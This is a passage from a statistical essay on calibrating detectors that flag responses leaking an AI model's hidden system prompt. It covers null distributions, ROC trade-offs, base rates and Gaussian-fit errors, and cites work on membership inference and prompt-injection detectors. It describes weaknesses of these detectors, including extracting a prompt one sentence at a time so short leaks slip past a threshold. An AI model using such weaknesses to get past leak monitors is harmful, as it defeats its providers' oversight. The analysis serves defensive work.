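The comparison responses would then come from a model given the same prompt with a stand-in for the secret. HumanWriterGPT would still decline to write code, and the shop assistant would still give its phone number, so neither behavior would count as evidence of a leak. But the provider would have to mark which parts of the prompt are secret, and Jiang and colleagues consider it inherently hard to define what is private in a prompt.

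Even this definition is too strict. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) put a four-digit PIN in the system prompt of the open model Qwen3-8B, told the model not to reveal it, and asked for ten random even numbers. They collected 50 lists under each of five prompts: four with different PINs and a control with no PIN. An observer with access to the model's weights could identify the prompt from a single list in 193 of 250 trials (77.2%), compared with 20% by chance. Accuracy stayed above 73% after the researchers removed every list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits, or a number that differed from it in one digit.

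This accuracy gives a lower bound on the mutual information. Fano's inequality relates the error rate of a guess to the uncertainty that remains, and it implies that a list carries on average at least 1.1 of the 2.3 bits needed to identify the prompt. The mutual information is therefore well above zero even for lists that no human reader would call a leak. When Bhardwaj and colleagues asked for numbers from 1 to 10 instead, the model wrote nearly the same list every time and accuracy fell to 20%. A strict mutual-information test would therefore classify one list of numbers as a leak and another as safe, depending on how much freedom the model had in writing it.

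The practical danger is narrower than the 77.2% suggests, because the observer needs the weights of the model that wrote the response. Using a different model to analyze Qwen3-8B's lists worked much less well. The effect also varies between models: in a test with six PINs and a control, where chance is 14.3%, accuracy was 68.6% for Qwen3-8B, 59.1% for Phi-3.5-Mini and 44.3% for OLMo-2-7B. For choosing the null, however, it is enough that the dependence exists, because a detector that had to catch 95% of all responses with any dependence on the secret would have to flag most lists of random numbers.

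The leak null therefore has to use a definition closer to what providers mean by a leak, which is a response whose content reveals something the provider wants hidden. That definition requires judgment, and it deliberately leaves out statistical traces like those Bhardwaj and colleagues found. For those traces, they recommend keeping credentials and sensitive records out of any context from which the model writes visible responses.

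### When nobody can sample the null

A provider who chooses the benign null can produce as many examples as its budget allows by running the model with its prompt and asking ordinary questions. Null examples are much harder to get for people who suspect that a company trained a model on their writing. They use membership inference, which tests whether a particular text was in the training data, usually based on the likelihood the model assigns to it. Their null hypothesis is that the company did *not* train on the text, and they need to limit false accusations.

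Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that they can't limit it. Let $D_0$ be the training data without the disputed text $x$, let $f$ be a model trained on it, and let $T(f, x)$ be the test's score, with $S$ the set of scores that lead to an accusation. The false-accusation rate is

$$\Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D_0)}\big[\,T(f,x) \in S\,\big].$$

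The probability is over training runs. Estimating it directly would require training many models without $x$, but outsiders usually don't know the training data or procedure, and retraining a large model is far too expensive.

The usual substitute is to test the one existing model on many other texts that it can't have seen, such as articles published after its training ended. Zhang and colleagues show that this can fail badly. Suppose that a model trained without $x$ has a loss of 0 or 1 on $x$ with equal probability (a low loss means that the model assigns the text a high probability), and always has a loss of 1 on other unseen texts. Accusing a developer whenever the loss on $x$ is below 0.5 would then falsely accuse half of innocent developers, but the false-accusation rate estimated from the other texts would be zero.

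Newer articles also mention newer events, so a model may predict them less well even if it never trained on the older ones. Comparing texts from just before and just after the training cut-off reduces this difference, but works only for texts from around that date, and the published cut-off date may be wrong. Unpublished drafts don't solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that hadn't trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to the "Harry Potter" version, because many other web pages are about him.

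A text's owner can avoid sampling the null distribution by planning ahead. Before publishing the text, the owner adds a string drawn at random from a large set $\mathcal{X}$. Later, the owner ranks all the strings in $\mathcal{X}$ by the probability the model assigns them, and makes an accusation only if the published string is among the top $k$. If the model's training was independent of the draw, the false-accusation rate is at most $k/|\mathcal{X}|$, because no more than $k$ strings can be in the top $k$. With a million strings and $k = 10$, the bound is 1 in 100,000. A provider could similarly put a random marker in its system prompt and flag any response that contains it. The marker would almost never appear by accident, but it would catch only leaks that copy that part of the prompt.

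Later work has changed the guarantee or the setting. In *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) limit the expected share of wrongly identified texts among all the texts they flag, and accept that guarantees for single texts are often unattainable. They calibrate on texts known to be unseen and assume that these have the same distribution as the unseen texts under test. A benchmark can satisfy this assumption by drawing both groups from one pool, but Zhang and colleagues say a claimant can't establish it for a commercial model.

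Some researchers have suggested counting near-copies of a training text as members too, much as a leak detector might count paraphrases. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) found in *What Really is a Member?* that membership tests remain unreliable under this looser definition, because someone who tampers with the training data can make them perform worse than random guessing.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) built the missing comparison for one small open model, OLMo 2 1B. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, had released enough for them to repeat a 50-billion-token stage of training in the original order. They inserted one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 matched pairs, and used the institute's own model as the version trained without those documents. Even with this nearly ideal reference, a cut-off that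 wrongly flagged 1% of the held-out documents flagged only 3.8% of the documents the model had seen once.

Their results also show how the wrong null can cause false alarms. Papers from arXiv, a repository of scientific papers, became more likely under the retrained model even if they were never inserted, because the model had trained on other arXiv papers. The papers' log-likelihood per token rose by 0.042 on average, and inserting a paper added only another 0.023. When Banaei and colleagues compared sets of 13 arXiv papers that the model had never trained on with unseen posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. With another version of the score, a cut-off that would flag 1% of unseen documents if their scores followed a standard normal distribution actually flagged 48%.

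A leak detector that uses prompt-free responses as its null makes the same mistake, because it treats everything the prompt changes as evidence of disclosure. Unlike a claimant in a copyright case, the provider can correct this by collecting benign responses written with the prompt. It may also help to do this separately for different kinds of request. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate cut-off for each type of document, again aiming to flag 1% of the unseen ones, the share of training documents they caught rose from 3.8% to 16.5%. A provider whose assistant writes both code and poems could likewise use a separate benign null for each, if it has enough examples of both.

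## How is the threshold computed, and what does a low false-alarm rate cost?

Once the provider has chosen a null distribution, the threshold and the resulting rate of missed leaks each take one line of arithmetic to compute. In an invented example, a detector's M is Gaussian for both benign and leaking responses. Benign responses, which the model writes with the system prompt in place, have a mean M of −0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Leaking responses have a mean of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.15.

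### From a rate to a cut-off

Start with the benign null, so that α limits false alarms. Let $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ be the mean and standard deviation of M for benign responses, $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ those for leaks, and $\Phi(z)$ the probability that a standard Gaussian variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below $z$. If the detector flags every response with M above $t$, its false-alarm rate is

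$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{t-\mu_0}{\sigma_0}\right).$$

Setting this equal to α and solving for $t$ gives

$$t = \mu_0 + z_\alpha\,\sigma_0 ,$$

where $z_\alpha$ is the value that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds with probability α. A leak goes undetected when its M is below $t$, so the missed-leak rate is $\Phi\big((t-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)$.

For α = 0.05, $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 and the threshold is −0.9 + 1.645 × 0.25 = −0.489. This is 1.26 standard deviations below the mean score for leaks, so if those scores follow a Gaussian distribution, about 10% of leaks fall below the threshold.

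| α (limit on false alarms) | $z_\alpha$ | Threshold on M | Missed leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.645 | −0.489 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 2.326 | −0.318 | 45% |
| 0.001 | 3.090 | −0.127 | 87% |

Going from one false alarm in 20 benign responses to one in 1,000 turns a detector that catches nine leaks in ten into one that catches about one in eight. Each step down the table raises the threshold by less than 0.2, but the scores of leaks are so tightly bunched that this is more than one of their standard deviations. At α = 0.001, the detector would only just catch the copied refund instruction from the earlier token table, which had an M of −0.12. (Even the one in eight is generous. The leak Gaussian puts 2.3% of its probability above zero, where M can never be, and the calculation counts those impossible scores as catches.)

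Higher scores for leaks would not be enough to catch 90% of them at α = 0.001. With the current standard deviations, the two means would have to be 3.090 × 0.25 + 1.282 × 0.15 = 0.96 apart. The benign mean is −0.9, so the leaks would need a mean M of +0.06, and no response can have an M that high. The provider would have to cut both standard deviations by a little over a third or use a different score.

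Under the leak null, the provider computes the threshold from the leak Gaussian as $\mu_1 - z_\alpha\sigma_1$. Limiting missed leaks to 5% gives −0.3 − 1.645 × 0.15 = −0.547, and about 8% of benign responses score above that. At α = 0.05, the threshold is therefore −0.489 under the benign null and −0.547 under the leak null. The lower threshold produces 29,000 more false alarms per million benign responses.

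### The ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows all four of the detector's thresholds together. It plots the share of leaks caught against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. This detector's curve passes through (0.001, 0.13), (0.01, 0.55), (0.05, 0.90) and (0.08, 0.95). A detector that flagged responses at random would follow the diagonal, catching, for example, 5% of leaks at a 5% false-alarm rate.

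For two Gaussians the curve has a formula, which Hughes (2020), in *On the Binormal Predictive Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve for the Joint Assessment*, gives for disease forecasts. In the notation used here,

$$\text{share of leaks caught} = \Phi\big(a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\big), \qquad a = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma_1}, \quad b = \frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1}.$$

In the example, a = 4 and b = 1.67. Here a measures how far apart the mean benign and leak scores are, and b determines how quickly the detection rate falls as α shrinks. When benign scores vary more than leak scores, b is above 1, and a strict α greatly reduces the detection rate.

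The slope of the curve, which is the detection gained per unit of false alarm, equals the likelihood ratio at the threshold, $f_1(t)/f_0(t)$, where $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the densities of M for benign responses and leaks. In the example, this ratio is 2.9 at α = 0.05, 25 at α = 0.01 and 102 at α = 0.001. At α = 0.01, lowering the false-alarm rate by another 0.1 percentage points therefore lowers detection by about 2.5 points. The same ratio appears when *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (Huang, 2026) analyzes how an error in the threshold affects each class.

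People often summarize an ROC curve by the area under it, which is the probability that a random leak scores higher than a random benign response. The example detector has a high area, 0.98, yet misses 87% of leaks at a strict setting. The area can also rank detectors in the wrong order. For example, a second invented detector has the same two means but standard deviations of 0.20 for benign responses and 0.30 for leaks.

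| | First detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Missed leaks at α = 0.05 | 10% | 18% |
| Missed leaks at α = 0.01 | 45% | 33% |
| Missed leaks at α = 0.001 | 87% | 52% |

The second detector has a smaller area under the ROC curve but catches many more leaks at low false-alarm rates, because its benign scores are less spread out, which allows a lower threshold. A provider that intends to run at α = 0.001 should compare detectors at that rate.

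### When one cut-off is not enough

So far the detector has flagged everything above a single value of M, which matches the lemma's rule only if the likelihood ratio rises with M. Taking the logarithm of one Gaussian density divided by the other gives

$$\log L(m) = \log\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1} + \frac{(m-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2} - \frac{(m-\mu_1)^2}{2\sigma_1^2}.$$

If both standard deviations equal σ, the squared terms in $m$ cancel, leaving a straight line:

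$$\log L(m) = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma^2}\left(m - \frac{\mu_0+\mu_1}{2}\right).$$

When the two standard deviations are equal, the log-likelihood ratio is a straight line in $m$. Leaks have the higher mean, so the line slopes upward and a single cut-off on $m$ is the best rule for every α. When the standard deviations differ, the log-likelihood ratio also has an $m^2$ term, with coefficient $\tfrac12(1/\sigma_0^2 - 1/\sigma_1^2)$, so it is a parabola in $m$.

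When leaks vary less than benign responses, as with the first detector, the coefficient is negative. The ratio then rises to a peak and falls, so the lemma's rule flags an interval of scores. For the first detector, the peak is at M = 0.04, just above the highest possible score, so the ratio rises across all possible scores and a single cut-off is the right rule.

That was lucky, because if the standard deviation for leaks were 0.10 instead of 0.15, the peak would move to −0.19, and at α = 0.01 the lemma's rule would flag only responses with M between −0.32 and −0.05. A verbatim copy of the system prompt with an M of −0.03 would go unflagged because it is too predictable to be a typical leak. The algebra is correct. Under these two Gaussians, such a score is stronger evidence of a leak than most scores, but not quite strong enough to be flagged. Under the same model, the interval catches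 57.9% of leaks and a plain cut-off catches 57.3%, so a provider using the interval would miss its most blatant leaks in exchange for catching about half a percentage point more leaks overall.

The second detector has the opposite problem because its leaks vary more than its benign responses. The coefficient is therefore positive, the parabola opens upward, and the rule flags two tails. The ratio is lowest at M = −1.38, and the flagged regions are symmetric about that point. At α = 0.05 the upper cut is at −0.57, so the lower cut is near −2.19, and the detector flags the very improbable text below it as a leak.

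Under both Gaussians, the chance of an M below −2.19 is less than one in a billion, so the ratio there depends entirely on how two fitted curves behave far from any data. But real users' requests can produce such values. If someone asks for a list of random two-digit numbers, and the model spreads its probability evenly over a hundred numbers and gives each comma a probability near 1, M will be about −2.3. The detector will then raise an alarm, although nothing about the response resembles the prompt.

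Hughes describes the same oddity in the ROC curve. With unequal variances, the curve for a single cut-off has a "hook" that dips below the diagonal, where the detector does worse than chance. The hook's importance depends on the ratio of the difference in means to the difference in standard deviations. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters for simulating multireader multicase confidence-of-disease rating*, a paper on simulating how doctors read scans, repeats a rule of thumb that the hook is noticeable when the absolute value of this ratio is below 2. The ratio is 6 for both detectors and 4 for the variant with the narrower leak distribution.

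In cases like these, a provider is better off using a single cut-off on M and ignoring the ratio's behavior in the far tails. This loses very little detection even if the Gaussians are exactly right, and it still gives sensible results if they aren't. PromptKeeper compares the ratio itself with $c$, so implementing it as Jiang and colleagues describe gives a flagging region that is an interval or two tails when the fitted variances produce that shape. Solving for the values of M at which the ratio equals $c$ takes a minute and shows which shape the region has.

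### Most alarms are false

Error rates are measured separately for leaks and benign responses, so they don't reflect how far benign responses outnumber leaks in a live service. Suppose the first detector checks a million responses a day, of which 100 are leaks.

| α (limit on false alarms) | False alarms per day | Leaks caught | Share of alarms that are leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50,000 | 90 | 0.18% |
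| 0.01 | 10,000 | 55 | 0.55% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 13 | 1.2% |

The last column is the detector's precision. If a fraction π of responses leak and the detector catches a share D of them, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)\,\alpha}.$$

With π = 0.0001, α has almost 10,000 times as much weight in the denominator as D, so catching every leak instead of 90% of them would barely change the first row.

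*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) shows that when intrusions are rare, most alarms will be false unless the false-alarm rate is very low. Axelsson's example is a small computer installation that logs a million audit records a day, about 20 of which come from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Citing studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, Axelsson suggests that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

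The same arithmetic applies to detectors for language models. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, which hides hostile instructions in a model's input. Their best fine-tuned detector looks nearly perfect on held-out data. With the detector unchanged, 89% of its alarms are real when nine in ten inputs are benign, but only 7% are real when 999 in 1,000 are benign.

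A stricter threshold can't fix the low precision in this example either. The odds that a response is a leak start at 1 to 9,999, and the likelihood ratio multiplies them. The first detector's ratio is highest at M = 0, the highest possible score, where it is 147. Even a response with that score has only about a 1.4% chance of being a leak, so no choice of α can raise the precision above that. To do better, the provider needs a second source of evidence, such as a direct comparison of the flagged response with the system prompt.

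How much low precision matters depends on what an alarm triggers. If a person spends one minute on each alarm, 50,000 alarms a day would take more than 800 hours to review, and suspending the accounts behind them would be indefensible. PromptKeeper only regenerates the response, so no one has to review its alarms. For that use, the false-alarm rate is a better measure of harm than precision. At α = 0.05, one benign user in twenty gets a replacement answer.

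Even a low false-alarm rate can be too high for deployment. *PromptShield* (2025), a paper on prompt injection, examines a popular detector that caught 22.8% of attacks at its default threshold and wrongly blocked 3% of harmless inputs, a rate the paper judges too high for practical use. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports detection at a false-alarm rate of 1% because a deployed detector processes benign text far more often than attacks. It also notes that it sets each threshold on the same benign data it uses for evaluation, which makes the detectors look better than they would in deployment, where a provider has to set the threshold before the traffic arrives.

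### Choosing α by cost

So what should α be? Nothing in the lemma answers this, and 0.05 is only a habit. One approach is to put a price on each error. Let a false alarm cost $c_F$ and a missed leak $c_M$, and suppose that the service produces $N_0$ benign and $N_1$ leaking responses a day. With missed-leak rate β, the expected daily cost is

$$N_0\,c_F\,\alpha + N_1\,c_M\,\beta .$$

*Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) uses the same sum for classifiers in general. Raising the threshold slightly saves $N_0 c_F f_0(t)$ per unit of M and costs $N_1 c_M f_1(t)$. The total is lowest where the two balance, which is where

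$$\frac{f_1(t)}{f_0(t)} = \frac{N_0\,c_F}{N_1\,c_M}.$$

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve, and the right side is the slope of the parallel straight lines that connect operating points with equal total cost. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* calls these iso-performance lines. The best threshold is at the point where the curve touches the iso-performance line nearest the top left corner.

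With 100 leaks in a million responses, the first detector's cheapest settings are as follows.

| Cost of a missed leak, in false alarms | Cheapest threshold | False-alarm rate | Missed leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Flag nothing | 0 | 100% |
| 100 | −0.131 | 0.1% | 87% |
| 1,000 | −0.399 | 2.3% | 25% |
| 10,000 | −0.556 | 8.4% | 4.4% |

The first row is correct. If a missed leak is less than about 68 times as bad as a false alarm, this detector does more harm than good at every threshold. Minimizing the total number of errors treats both kinds as equally bad, so the detector would never raise an alarm. Al-Labadi, Evans and Liang (2022), in *ROC Analyses Based on Measuring Evidence Using the Relative Belief Ratio*, derive the condition under which two Gaussians have a finite error-minimizing cut-off. They also found the problem in data on 646 men with COVID-19, 52 of whom died. Age separated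 the men who died from the survivors fairly well, but the cut-off that minimized the number of errors was about 86 years, higher than the age of any survivor in the data. A doctor using it to decide who needed extra care would have missed most of the men who died.

A Neyman-Pearson threshold doesn't depend on how bad each kind of error is or how common leaks are, whereas ordinary classification, as *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) points out, minimizes a weighted sum of the two errors. Both approaches set a cut-off on the likelihood ratio, but they respond differently when leaks become more common. Suppose that a missed leak is as bad as 1,000 false alarms and that attackers increase the number of leaks from 100 to 1,000 a day. A detector that minimizes the weighted sum should then lower its threshold, which raises its false-alarm rate from 2.3%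 to 8.4%. A Neyman-Pearson detector keeps the same threshold and false-alarm rate, so more leaks get through.

Which response is better depends on what the provider has promised and to whom. Adapting to a real wave of attacks is sensible, but it lets attackers worsen the service for everyone else by attacking more often. A fixed α protects benign users from that. The review *Imbalanced classification* (2020) makes the related criticism that cost-based methods require the user to know the costs and still don't explicitly guarantee a false-alarm rate.

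Knowing how much harm each kind of error does is the harder part. Huang gives the example of medical screening, where a wrong result can cause anxiety and pain that nobody can measure precisely, so doctors fix the accuracy for one group and make it as high as they can for the other. Similarly, the owner of a system prompt may be sure that a leak is worse than a clumsy answer without knowing whether it is 400 or 4,000 times worse.

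The provider can still weigh false alarms against missed leaks when choosing α, by calculating the trade-off at a given α. For the first detector, dividing 9,999 by the slope of the ROC curve at α gives the number of extra false alarms for each additional leak caught.

| α (limit on false alarms) | Extra false alarms per further leak caught |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 98 |
| 0.01 | 400 |
| 0.05 | 3,400 |

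A provider could start from the number of answers it is willing to regenerate each day, say 10,000, which gives α = 0.01. It could then consider whether it would accept another 400 worse answers to stop one more leak. If it clearly would, α is too low, and if it clearly would not, α is too high. This takes a rough judgment about one trade-off instead of a value for every error. It also requires an estimate of how common leaks are, but the limit on false alarms holds even if that estimate is wrong.

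The sum of costs also counts each leak as separate damage. This suits a service whose hidden text differs between users, such as one that retrieves medical records, where stopping 90 of 100 leaks protects 90 patients. But if all 100 leaks disclose the same system prompt, the ten that get through may do the provider as much damage as all 100 would have. Accepting 50,000 false alarms a day to stop the other 90 would then prevent very little damage.

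## When does the Gaussian approximation break the promised rate?

Every threshold in the last worked example was calculated from a mean and a standard deviation, assuming that M is Gaussian. The nominal false-alarm rate is the rate the detector would have if that assumption were true. The realised rate depends on the true distribution of M, and at strict settings it can be more than ten times the nominal rate, even when the mean and standard deviation are exactly right.

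The false-alarm rate exceeds α only if more null responses lie beyond the cut-off than the Gaussian predicts. If fewer do, the limit holds but the detector loses power. A poor fit to the alternative distribution only makes the predicted miss rate inaccurate.

### Why M might be Gaussian

M is an average of many terms. By the central limit theorem, the average of n independent terms with mean μ and standard deviation τ approaches a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation τ/√n as n grows. Tokens aren't independent, since each one depends on those before it, but some versions of the theorem allow dependent terms. In the martingale version, we subtract from each term its expected value given all the earlier tokens, so the remainder has mean zero whatever those tokens were. Under fairly mild conditions, the sum of these remainders, suitably scaled, approaches a Gaussian.

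Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaDetectGPT*, used this theorem to tell machine-written text from human text. Let $E_i$ and $V_i$ be the mean and variance of the log-probability over all the tokens the model might have written at position i. Leaving out a transformation that AdaDetectGPT learns from data, its score is

$$T = \frac{\sum_i (\log p_i - E_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i V_i}} .$$

If the model wrote the text, T approximately follows a standard Gaussian, so a standard normal table gives the cut-off for any α. Here α limits the share of machine-written text that the detector misses, much as PromptKeeper's α limits missed leaks.

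Zhou and colleagues checked the approximation by applying two standard normality tests to scores from three datasets and two models, and it did well. Eleven of the twelve p-values were 0.10 or higher, and the lowest was 0.026, which is unremarkable among twelve. But such tests mostly check the middle of a distribution. The main experiments used 500 machine-written passages per dataset, of which an average of only 0.5 would fall in the most extreme 0.1%.

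They also proved a bound on the error. For a text of L tokens, the expected miss rate is at most

$$\alpha + O\!\left(\frac{\log L}{\sqrt{L}}\right) + O\!\left(\big(\mathbb{E}|V_L - 1|\big)^{1/3}\right),$$

where $V_L$ compares the randomness in a particular text with the average over texts. The bound shows that the error vanishes as texts get longer, provided that $V_L$ settles down to 1. It doesn't give a usable figure for any particular length. The constants are unspecified, and if they were 1, the middle term alone would be 0.46 at 100 tokens and still 0.09 at 10,000. The error terms are also added to α rather than multiplied by it. An extra half a percentage point hardly matters at α = 0.05, but it turns 0.1% into 0.6%.

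A leak detector can't simply borrow this result, because PromptKeeper's M isn't centered token by token. M splits into two parts:

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i E_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\log p_i - E_i) .$$

The theorem covers the second part. The first part measures the expected predictability of the text under the model. It depends on what the response is about and need not follow a Gaussian distribution across responses.

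The first part also carries most of the evidence of a leak. When the model copies an instruction, it is nearly certain of each token, so $E_i$ is close to 0. Centering would remove this evidence. The model writes both the leaking and the benign responses, so T would be roughly standard Gaussian for both and would barely separate them. AdaDetectGPT avoids this problem because it compares the model's text with human text, which isn't sampled from the model. A leak detector based on M has to keep the first part, which the theorem leaves out.

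### The ceiling at zero

A token's log-probability cannot exceed 0. If the log-probabilities in benign responses have a mean of −0.9 and a standard deviation of 2.5, their distribution must be strongly skewed, with most values near 0 and a few far below it. Averaging over 100 tokens reduces this skew but does not remove it.

Suppose the tokens are independent and their negative log-probabilities follow a gamma distribution, a common model for lopsided positive quantities. Suppose also that M has a mean of −0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.25 over 100 tokens, as in the base example. M then has a long tail toward low scores and a short one toward high scores, so the threshold of −0.489 gives a false-alarm rate of about 2.9% instead of 5%. This is within the 5% limit, but the threshold is stricter than necessary and misses more leaks. A threshold of −0.532 would also meet the limit, and with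 Gaussian leak scores it would miss 6% of leaks instead of 10%.

At very strict settings, the detector never raises an alarm. For α = 0.0001, the Gaussian formula puts the threshold at +0.03, which no response can reach.

With a leak null, the same asymmetry pushes the miss rate above the promised rate, because the responses the detector misses are those in the long tail. Leak scores cluster closer to the ceiling than benign scores do, so they are likely to be more skewed. The following table keeps the leak mean of −0.3 and standard deviation of 0.15 but replaces the Gaussian with a gamma distribution for −M.

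| α (limit on missed leaks) | Threshold from the Gaussian fit | Realised missed-leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.547 | 6.8% |
| 1% | −0.649 | 2.7% |
| 0.1% | −0.764 | 0.9% |

At 5% the error is tolerable. At 0.1% the detector misses nine times as many leaks as it should.

Jiang and colleagues cite work on membership inference as precedent for their Gaussians. One of the papers they cite is by Carlini and colleagues (2021), *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, who did fit two Gaussians, but not to log-probabilities. Their attack trains many "shadow" models, half with the example under test and half without it, and records how confident each model is in the example's correct label. If p is that confidence, the attack first converts it to

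$$\phi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which has no ceiling, and fits the Gaussians to the result. Carlini and colleagues did this because neither the confidence nor its logarithm was close to Gaussian. On a standard set of small images, the choice of statistic changed the share of training examples caught at low false-positive rates by orders of magnitude, although the area under the ROC curve barely moved. On several datasets, fitting Gaussians *without* the conversion often made the attack worse.

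PromptKeeper adopts the Gaussians without mentioning the conversion. This has some justification because M averages over many tokens, so a central limit argument supports the approximation, as it would not for the log-probability of a single image label. A provider could also remove the ceiling by applying φ to $e^M$, the typical probability per token.

The precedent is also weaker because Carlini and colleagues used the Gaussians to rank examples, then read the detection rate off the measured ROC curve at a chosen false-positive rate. A ranking can be excellent even if the fitted tails are wrong, but PromptKeeper computes its cut-off from the fitted tail, so the fit must be accurate there. Their Gaussians also describe one example's score across many retrained models, whereas PromptKeeper's describe the scores of many responses from one model. Because the text stays the same across the retrained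 models, their results give little evidence about whether scores stay Gaussian when the text varies.

### One curve for mixed traffic

An assistant's ordinary traffic may include code, poems, stock refusals and several languages, which differ in how predictable they are. Even if M is Gaussian within each kind of text, it generally won't be Gaussian overall.

Two invented mixtures of benign responses each have the base example's overall mean M of −0.9 and standard deviation of 0.25. In the first, 80% of responses are prose with a mean of −1.0 and 20% are code with a mean of −0.5, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.15. In the second, 98% are ordinary answers with a mean of about −0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.22. The other 2% repeat text that the user pasted in, with a mean of about −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05.

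| Nominal false-alarm rate | Realised rate, prose and code | Realised rate, answers and repeated text |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.4% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.13% | 1.4% |

A provider who checked the second mixture at α = 0.05 would find nothing wrong. At α = 0.001, the same fit gives 14 times the promised number of false alarms. Nearly all of them fall on users who asked the model to repeat their own text, and these users are too rare to affect the fit much.

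The overall rate also doesn't show which users get the false alarms. At α = 0.05, the detector for prose and code wrongly flags 47% of the code and about 0.03% of the prose. If PromptKeeper regenerated the flagged answers, almost half of the programmers' answers would come from a model that hadn't seen the provider's instructions.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran into this mixing problem with real data in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees*. They wanted to limit how often their detector wrongly flags human writing, but the distribution of its score varied substantially across eight categories of human text, including legislation, news and user reviews. The user therefore selects a category, and the detector compares the text only with human writing of that kind. If the user doesn't know the category, the detector uses whichever one gives the weakest evidence that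 the text is machine-written. This protects writers in every category, but the detector misses more machine text.

In the same paper, Zhou and colleagues estimate the null distribution from human texts instead of assuming it is Gaussian. Human writers don't draw their words from the model's probabilities, so the martingale argument for a standard Gaussian score no longer applies.

A good Gaussian fit can also be misleading. PromptKeeper's leak calibration set consists only of translations. It may well pass a normality test, but the test can't detect kinds of leak that aren't in the set.

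### Short responses score more erratically

Length deserves separate treatment because it changes the spread of M even when the subject stays the same. With independent tokens and a token standard deviation of 2.5, the standard deviation of M is 2.5/√n: 0.25 for 100 tokens, 0.50 for 25 and 0.125 for 400. Suppose the provider calibrates on 100-token responses and keeps the resulting threshold of −0.489 for everything. The threshold is 0.411 above the benign mean, so the false-alarm rate for a response of n tokens is

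$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.411\,\sqrt{n}}{2.5}\right).$$

Treating tokens as independent is an extreme case, however, because it rules out lasting differences between responses. In the last column below, responses are also assumed to differ in their underlying predictability, with a standard deviation of 0.20 at every length. The token noise is reduced to 1.5 so that the total standard deviation at 100 tokens is still 0.25.

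| Tokens in the response | False alarms, independent tokens | False alarms, with lasting differences |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 21% | 13% |
| 100 | 5% | 5% |
| 400 | 0.05% | 2.7% |

So a detector that meets the promised false-alarm rate on paragraphs can falsely flag one short reply in five. The Gaussian puts some 25-token responses above zero, which is impossible, but the gamma version from earlier also gives about 21%. Real responses probably behave more like the last column, since a poem stays less predictable than a legal notice however long it is. Even in that column, short replies get almost five times as many false alarms as long ones.

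The same thing happens to missed leaks when the null hypothesis is that the response is a leak. If tokens are independent, a threshold that misses 5% of 100-token leaks misses 21% of 25-token leaks. An attacker can exploit this by asking for the prompt one sentence at a time, which yields shorter responses whose scores vary more than those of the calibration leaks.

Calibrating on a realistic range of lengths brings the *average* false-alarm rate closer to α, but short responses still produce a disproportionate share of the false alarms. It also creates another mixture of narrow and wide Gaussians. When these have the same mean, the mixture has heavier tails than a single Gaussian with the same standard deviation as the mixture, so the fit again understates the rate of extreme scores.

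### Twenty responses are not many

So far we have assumed that the provider knows the mean and standard deviation exactly. In practice it estimates both, and the estimation error makes the realised false-alarm rate higher than α on average, even if M is Gaussian.

Suppose the provider scores m calibration responses, finds a sample mean $\bar M$ and sample standard deviation s, and sets the threshold at $\bar M + z_\alpha s$. A new benign score differs from $\bar M$ by a Gaussian amount with variance σ²(1 + 1/m), because both the new score and the sample mean vary. Dividing by s instead of σ turns this into Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than the Gaussian. Averaged over all the calibration sets the provider might have drawn, the false-alarm rate is

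$$\Pr\!\left(t_{m-1} > \frac{z_\alpha}{\sqrt{1 + 1/m}}\right),$$

where $t_{m-1}$ is a Student variable with m − 1 degrees of freedom.

| Nominal rate | Average realised rate, 20 responses | Rate that one set of 20 in ten exceeds | Average realised rate, 100 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 12% | 5.2% |
| 1% | 1.75% | 4% | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.35% | 0.9% | 0.14% |

Errors in the threshold don't cancel out because the tail is curved. A threshold that is too low adds more false alarms than one that is too high by the same amount removes. At α = 0.001, the average false-alarm rate is three and a half times the nominal rate. The third column matters more to an individual provider, who calibrates once and then keeps the threshold. One provider in ten will have a false-alarm rate above 0.9% and won't be able to tell from the calibration responses. The same figures apply to missed leaks when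 the null hypothesis is that a leak occurred.

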